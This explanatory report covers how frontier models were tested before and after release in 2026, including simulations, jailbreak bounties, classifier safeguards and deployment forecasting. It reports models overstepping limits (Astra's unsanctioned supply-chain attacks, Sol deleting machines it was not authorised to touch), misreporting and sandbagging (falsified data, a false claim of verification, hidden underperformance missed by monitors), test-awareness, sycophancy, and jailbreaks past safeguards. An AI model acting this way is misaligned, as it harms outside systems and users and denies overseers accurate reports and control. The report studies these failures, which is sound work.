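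Before Astra's release, AISI recreated this situation safely by having other AI systems simulate the whole internet, including the software projects and the people running them. Astra again had its classifiers off. According to OpenAI's system card, it took part in out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher figure. Even the 12% rate is hard to reconcile with Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot.

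The fall from 12% to 0.4% is reassuring for customers who write careful instructions, but less so for everyone else, because people often leave out rules that seem obvious, as AISI itself did in July. Astra often requested permission before acting, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than the earlier models Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Both findings can be true because each test covers only a few situations, so it is risky to describe a model as simply "better aligned". AISI published its comparison on 28 September, 25 days after Astra was released to the public.

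Astra's defenders could reply that it often suspected the internet was fake, sometimes for good reasons, and that attacking an imaginary project hurts nobody. AISI accepts that its results would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation. AISI's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about this defence. It found that Mythos 5 frequently decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

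Testers' mistakes can also lead a model to believe wrongly that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is dangerous because it will sometimes be wrong about that. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to suspect a simulation.

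### When a model recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one of its scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also read Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. With its reasoning at maximum, Astra mentioned being tested in 51% of samples. Given this awareness and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's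 alignment either way.

The rule of three shows how much evidence recognition can destroy. Suppose a model passes *n* tests without misbehaving, recognises a share *a* of them, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other *n*(1 − *a*) tests reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 3/*n* to:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

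If a model passes all 1,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the bound is 0.3%. If it recognises half of them, the bound is 0.6%, which is still useful. At 90% recognition the bound is 3%, and at 99% it is 30%, which rules out very little. If the model recognises every test, the lab can learn nothing from a perfect record about what the model will do in real use, however many tests there were.

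By this calculation, Astra's 51% would only double the bound. The real effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. Recognition is also probably concentrated in the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour, such as those with an unguarded password or an easy way to cheat, because these are the most likely to look staged.

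Labs can reduce the problem by building tests from real past work, which is one reason OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on its own staff's coding tasks. They can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so, and experimented with suppressing the internal patterns associated with that recognition. If a model behaves just as well with those patterns suppressed, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on recognising the test. Examining internal activity seems more promising than making scenarios more realistic, because models keep getting better at recognising artificial ones.

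Capability tests have a similar weakness because a model may *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model was trying. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly, based on experiments in which it told the model to underperform. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Sandbagging matters more for low ratings than for high ones, so it bears on the finding that Astra falls short of OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It can't explain Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

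Good results can therefore still rule out crude faults that show up often even when the model suspects a test, and abilities that the model lacks even when it is doing its best. Tests can miss misbehaviour that is rare or that appears only when the model believes nobody is checking. Labs rely partly on monitoring to catch such behaviour, but OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't give a figure for the limit.

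## Tests of safeguards: from Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure its dangerous abilities. Before a lab releases the model to the public, someone also has to attack it with the safeguards on. The clearest public record of such testing comes from Anthropic, which kept one model in a restricted preview in April 2026, released a similar one to the public in June, switched it off three days later and brought it back in July.

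### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

On 7 April, Anthropic for the first time published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale. In tests, the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

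Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this, since none of its thresholds covers hacking. The company rates hacking ability in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with laws such as SB 53. That document has two tiers, and a model reaches the upper one if it can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed even Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the lower tier.

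Anthropic had chosen to restrict the model, so it also had to decide when to lift the restriction. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that were, as it later put it, "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This was a step forward, because few labs have stated any condition for ending a restricted preview. But Anthropic didn't specify how many hours of attack the safeguards had to withstand or what share of attacks they had to stop.

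On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began, Anthropic declared its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had the new safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and went to the vetted Glasswing partners as an upgrade, so they kept access to the hacking abilities. Mythos Preview itself never became generally available.

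### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, but the case for release rested mainly on classifiers that work in two stages. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines the exchange and the probe's result, then decides whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges, including attacks generated by its own automated testers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the main model acts on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

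On most of Anthropic's products, when a user's request is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice explaining the switch. The switch is worthwhile because Opus 4.8 is much less capable of hacking. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote a working attack in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 without safeguards. In another hacking test, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

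The classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, attempts to train rival models on Fable 5's answers, and work on building frontier models. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

In early use, the classifiers handed a request over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and it includes the many users who never ask about hacking or biology, so it isn't a false positive rate. Suppose that 6% of sessions touch on the subjects the classifiers cover. A 5% handover rate would then mean that most of those sessions included a handover. A security engineer could therefore find Fable 5 nearly useless even if the average user noticed no problem.

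### What the testers found before release

Anthropic gave its testers a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware and exploiting known flaws. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed, the reason would be its safeguards, not a lack of skill. The testers looked for task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to do one forbidden thing, and universal jailbreaks, which get it to do most or all of them.

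| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
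| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One attack on a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

Two other companies completed none of their assigned tasks. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and Fable 5 answered none of the questions.

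The automated attacker allows the most direct comparison between models. According to the trade publication SC Media, it succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale, and 5.4% of the time against Fable 5. But Fable 5's abilities are much more dangerous if misused, so a tenfold improvement in safeguards may still not be enough.

Anthropic came closest to stating a standard when it wrote that it expected the classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI probably fits that description best of the testers. Its staff needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, and about two more days to get it to carry out some steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still improving their method when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these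 times didn't measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models, because the testers had needed to adapt their methods to longer tasks.

Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 before its most informative test had finished. In Anthropic's defence, testing of this kind has no natural end, and AISI had not found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic could have agreed with AISI beforehand how many days the test would run, and made the release depend on the result.

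The standard had also shifted since April. At the launch, Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them "before they are used at scale". This goal is more realistic than reliable prevention, but it requires different evidence. A lab would have to show that it can find and fix a jailbreak before criminals can profit from it, but attacks on the classifiers measure only how long criminals need to find one.

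### What 1,000 hours without a success can show

The bug bounty was the most quotable part of the evidence, with more than 1,000 hours of attack and no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of success is:

3 / 1,000 hours ≈ 1 per 333 hours

The bounty's result is therefore compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of similar effort. Attackers can put in that much time quickly once a model is public. If 2,000 people each spent five hours attacking Fable 5 in its first week, they would spend 10,000 hours in total and, at that rate, find about 30 universal jailbreaks. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to tell.

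Even this bound treats all hours of attack as roughly alike. If only ten of the 1,000 hours came from people skilled enough to have any chance, the bound for those people would be 3/10 per hour, or about one universal jailbreak every three hours. Anthropic's figures give some reason to suspect such a mixture, because 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds on average. Many participants were probably making quick variations on an idea, and AISI's staff achieved more in a few hours than most of them did in the whole competition.

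A skilled attacker can also learn something about the classifier from each blocked request, so the hundredth hour may be more productive than the first. By contrast, one patient's side effect doesn't make the next patient's more likely. An attacker who succeeds can then publish the method for people who have no skill.

The conditions of the bounty made it easier for the safeguards to hold. Anthropic acknowledges that participants couldn't use the model's API, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Most participants attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Only the private competition used Fable 5. If its 2,000 submissions took as long on average as the public attempts, they total about 20 hours, and the bound for Fable 5 is one jailbreak per seven hours.

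In some ways, real attackers face a harder task than the bounty participants did. Participants could fail as often as they liked, whereas a criminal who keeps triggering the classifiers may attract attention. Anthropic can also fix a jailbreak once it learns of one. The bounty was good evidence that amateurs would struggle to break Fable 5's safeguards, but it was little evidence of how experts with time and money would fare.

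### Amazon's report and the export-control order

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), citing Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic's chief executive on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. The order required Anthropic to get an export licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, even one living in the United States. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news service, reports that Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

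Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

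The government's reasons are known mainly from unnamed officials, who objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the reported jailbreak. One told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken the model had alarmed the administration, which asked Anthropic to pause the release and issued the order after Anthropic declined. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

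According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published soon afterwards, noted that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons, and called the order's breadth unprecedented. It also reported speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

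Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, not to any of the abilities that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview.

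If that is right, Amazon's researchers gained nothing they couldn't have gotten from a model already on sale. This is a good argument about the examples in the report, but a weaker one about the technique, because someone else might have used it to get something more dangerous. Anthropic says that this didn't happen, and that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and this account of the government's view comes from Anthropic.

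Amazon's finding was consistent with the evidence from before the launch. Anthropic had already reported task-specific jailbreaks and said it expected more. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much one narrow jailbreak mattered, and neither had said beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify taking a model off the market.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. A persistent attacker could still get past it. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The greater limitation is that the figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier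 will block new ones.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns, it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before future releases. The first release had depended only on Anthropic's judgement and the second also depended on the government's, but nobody published a standard that the safeguards had to meet for either release.

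### The safety margin and its cost

Much of the argument over Amazon's report concerned the *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The most useful abilities in cybersecurity are also the most dangerous, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories.

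| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
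| Benign | Debugging; repairing known flaws; installing security updates | Allow |

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. A wide margin makes the classifiers harder to beat, because an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only this kind of material.

Because attacks are rare, a wider margin blocks many harmless requests for each extra attack it stops. Suppose that 100 requests in every million are attacks, and that a classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. It would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If a wider margin raised those rates to 99.9% and 3%, the classifier would stop, on average, about one more attack per million requests and block about 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on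 what the extra attack would have done. It might well be worthwhile to prevent an attack on a hospital, but it plainly isn't to prevent the theft of a gaming account.

Anthropic knowingly accepted this drawback for Fable 5 because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly. It sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of affected biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad, though he still considered Fable 5 the best model available. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

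Anthropic later relaxed some of these limits. Any customer may use Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, to look for vulnerabilities in *source code*, the form in which programmers write software. The model is still not allowed to look for them in finished programs without their source code, which is more often an attacker's job. Anthropic relaxed the limits because it had changed its view of where defenders gain more than attackers do, not because it had decided that hacking was less dangerous. The change probably made some of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain in June available to everyone less than three months later. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, although Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless work than its contemporary Opus 5.

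### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute in June might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had shared a way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed one when it announced Fable 5's return, and began developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

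Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

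A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. Amazon's technique would presumably also be CJS-0, since by Anthropic's account weaker models could do everything in the report.

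Scoring against existing tools makes sense for a single finding, but it has the same weakness as the labs' arguments from marginal risk, because each poorly guarded model that a company releases lowers the score of the next jailbreak. Adding the scores also means that a jailbreak that unlocks extremely dangerous abilities but is known only to one trusted researcher could get a similar total to a milder one that anybody can look up. The power to raise a level helps, but it relies on the same judgement that the scale was supposed to make consistent.

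A developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model also has a reason to find that it added no capability, and a competitor or a hostile official may have a reason to find the opposite. With the scale, they would at least have to say which score they dispute. In June, the argument would have been about capability gain, and testers could have settled much of it by giving Amazon's examples to other models, as Anthropic did.

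Anthropic called the scale an early draft in July. By September it was using the scale in its system cards, reporting that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That claim is weaker than its June report of no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not count.

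The evidence for Fable 5.1 included more attacks on the model itself. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it, sent more than 6,500 requests, and got neither a universal jailbreak nor a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by another company, Gray Swan, got useful answers to only two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. These are better tests than the June bounty. But by the rule of three, 74 hours of testing rules out only universal jailbreaks that such testers would find more often than about once in 25 hours.

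### GPT-5.6 and automated attacks

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was suspended, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, whose largest version is called Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, a different approach to the shortage of skilled human attackers. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and OpenAI counted the hours in units of the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. A thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do that much work.

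The 700,000 GPU-hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1,000 hours of human effort, because nobody has established how many GPU-hours match an hour of an expert's time. Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can, and can repeat the whole search whenever the lab changes a classifier. But they may miss ideas that would occur to a creative person, which is why OpenAI also hired human experts.

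The rule of three can't turn the 700,000 hours into a bound either, because it requires a record with no successes, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many jailbreaks the search found. OpenAI also used what the search found to strengthen the safeguards. This was sensible, but it means that most of the hours went into attacking safeguards that OpenAI then changed. To get a clean measurement, a lab would have to freeze the finished safeguards and attack them again, preferably with methods it had not used while building them. Outsiders would learn more from the share of those attacks that succeeded than from a count of hours.

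OpenAI committed to running automated attacks continuously after it released GPT-5.6 more widely, and to reproducing, fixing and retesting any jailbreak that people reported. Continuous testing suits a product whose safeguards keep changing, because customers may no longer be using the version that was tested before launch.

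## What use during a preview can show

OpenAI also used the GPT-5.6 preview to study whether honest customers can get their work done, which automated attacks can't show. GPT-5.6's safeguards may pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they sometimes block legitimate security work. OpenAI wrote that this was "part of what the preview is designed to test", and that feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before wider release.

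A preview is a good way to measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Customers notice when they are blocked and have good reason to complain, and false positives are common enough to count. If a classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests, a sample of 10,000 harmless requests will contain about 100 blocks, enough to estimate that the rate is between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The customers in OpenAI's preview were trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the US government, so OpenAI could assume that nearly every block was a mistake.

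The preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to the public launch on 9 July, which Politis reported in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what rate of false positives would have been too high, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards passed.

### Surprises in ordinary use

Real users give a model tasks that its testers never thought of. In 2025, for example, OpenAI realised that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a priority for the company. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes this change.

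Long tasks also produce failures that short tests tend to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes several from the company's own use of Sol as a coding agent. One user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working files. It later reported that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't.

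OpenAI thinks Sol's persistence is part of the cause. A persistent model is useful on a ten-hour job, but also more likely to bypass an obstacle when it should stop and ask. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol's work, particularly on long tasks.

Some misuse is visible only across many sessions. A person planning an attack can divide it into questions that each look harmless and ask them on different days, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may never flag them. When GPT-5.6's safeguards flag something, OpenAI can review other conversations from the same account, which helps it distinguish a persistent attacker from a security engineer who uses the same technical terms. A preview with trusted partners can show what the engineer's normal work looks like, but it will probably contain few examples of an attacker's behavior.

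### What Anthropic learned from Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from its restricted preview of Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, about six weeks into the preview, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity with the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of these vulnerabilities, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

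Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. Of those checked, about 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because the software was in use and nobody knew the answers beforehand.

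The preview also showed that people couldn't repair flaws as fast as Mythos Preview found them, which no test of the model would have revealed. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The patch count was low partly because most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it was probably missing some patches.

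This backlog matters for deciding when to end a preview, because members of the public with a similar model could find the same unpatched flaws. Anthropic could have made release depend on how many of these flaws the maintainers had fixed. That would have been a good criterion, because it measures whether the preview has achieved its protective purpose.

Project Glasswing revealed much less about safeguards. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it declared its safeguards good enough and released Fable 5. The partners' discoveries could not have justified that change, because those discoveries showed only how much the model helped defenders.

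### What a million quiet sessions rule out

Suppose a lab's preview runs for a million sessions without a serious incident. By the rule of three, which gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, the 95% upper bound is:

3 / 1,000,000 = 3 incidents per million sessions

If the public then uses the system for a billion sessions a day, that rate would produce:

1,000,000,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 3,000 incidents a day

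| Preview sessions without a serious incident | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents a day at a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 per million | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To rule out more than one incident a day, a lab would need three days of incident-free traffic at full public scale, far more than any restricted preview will provide. Whether the lab needs such a low limit depends on what it counts as an incident. It might tolerate 3,000 lost documents a day among a billion sessions, but not 3,000 successful attacks on hospitals.

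The calculation assumes that the lab would notice every incident. If it notices only a share *d* of them, a clean record limits only the incidents it would have noticed, and the bound on the true rate becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If monitoring catches one incident in ten, a million sessions with no detected incidents are still consistent with a rate of up to 30 incidents per million, or 30,000 a day at a billion sessions a day. This is a serious problem for misuse in particular, because users will complain about requests that were wrongly blocked but criminals won't report requests that should have been.

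The sessions also have to be reasonably independent. If each of 50 companies runs one automated job of its own 20,000 times, the lab has a million sessions but only 50 examples of how companies use the model. For a fault that depends on how a company sets up its system, the useful sample size is 50, and the bound is 3/50, or 6% of companies.

### Why trusted partners reveal little about attackers

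More sessions don't help if the wrong people are using the system. Suppose that one public session in 10,000 comes from someone trying to do serious harm, and that the safeguards fail in a tenth of those sessions. The public rate is then:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 10 incidents per million sessions

Suppose the lab first ran a preview of a million sessions with trusted partners, none of whom tried to do harm. It would have recorded no incidents and calculated a bound of 3 per million, less than a third of the true public rate. Even if the safeguards failed against every attacker, making the public rate 100 per million, the preview would still have recorded no incidents. The rule of three is still valid here, but its bound applies only to the population sampled, which included no attackers.

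Adding more vetted partners doesn't solve this. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That roughly quadrupled the number of organisations with access, and Anthropic probably learned a lot about different kinds of software. But each new partner had to meet Anthropic's requirements, which were meant to keep out the people whose behaviour was most in doubt.

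A lab can partly fill the gap by giving hired red-teamers ordinary preview accounts without telling the staff who watch for misuse. This would test the monitoring and account reviews as well as the classifiers. OpenAI continued its expert red-teaming during the GPT-5.6 preview. The evidence about hostile users then comes from the red-teamers, regardless of how many sessions other users completed.

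Trusted partners also use a model differently from the public even when neither intends harm. A bank security team's use of a model won't show how it talks to a lonely teenager. OpenAI similarly warns that outside use of Sol differs from its staff's use, so it treats staff use mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

### The update that users liked

Ordinary users can also give misleading evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tended to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

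Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

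The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because users did like the answers. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward to train the model, and believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to help judge the updated model. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up tends to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. To test such a model properly, the lab needs a measure it didn't train on, such as experts' ratings of whether the advice was sound.

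OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It now treats behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, and has promised to do so on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to experts' hands-on checks, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI didn't specify how many experts have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. The next borderline case will therefore again depend on whether someone is willing to hold back a version that users like.

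### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A lab can learn some of what a preview would show before anyone uses the new model. OpenAI's researchers describe a method called *deployment simulation*, in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
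2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Use another model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds. The share of bad answers is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from applying simulated deployment to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the cases where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. The simulation's median forecast was off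 by a factor of 1.5.

Simulated conversations also looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or tests, it labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce. On the measure they had chosen in advance, the simulation was also no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better mainly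 where behaviour had changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful.

OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also don't include the new tasks people will try with a better model. Each simulation ends after one answer from the model, so an attacker in the sample can't study that answer and try again.

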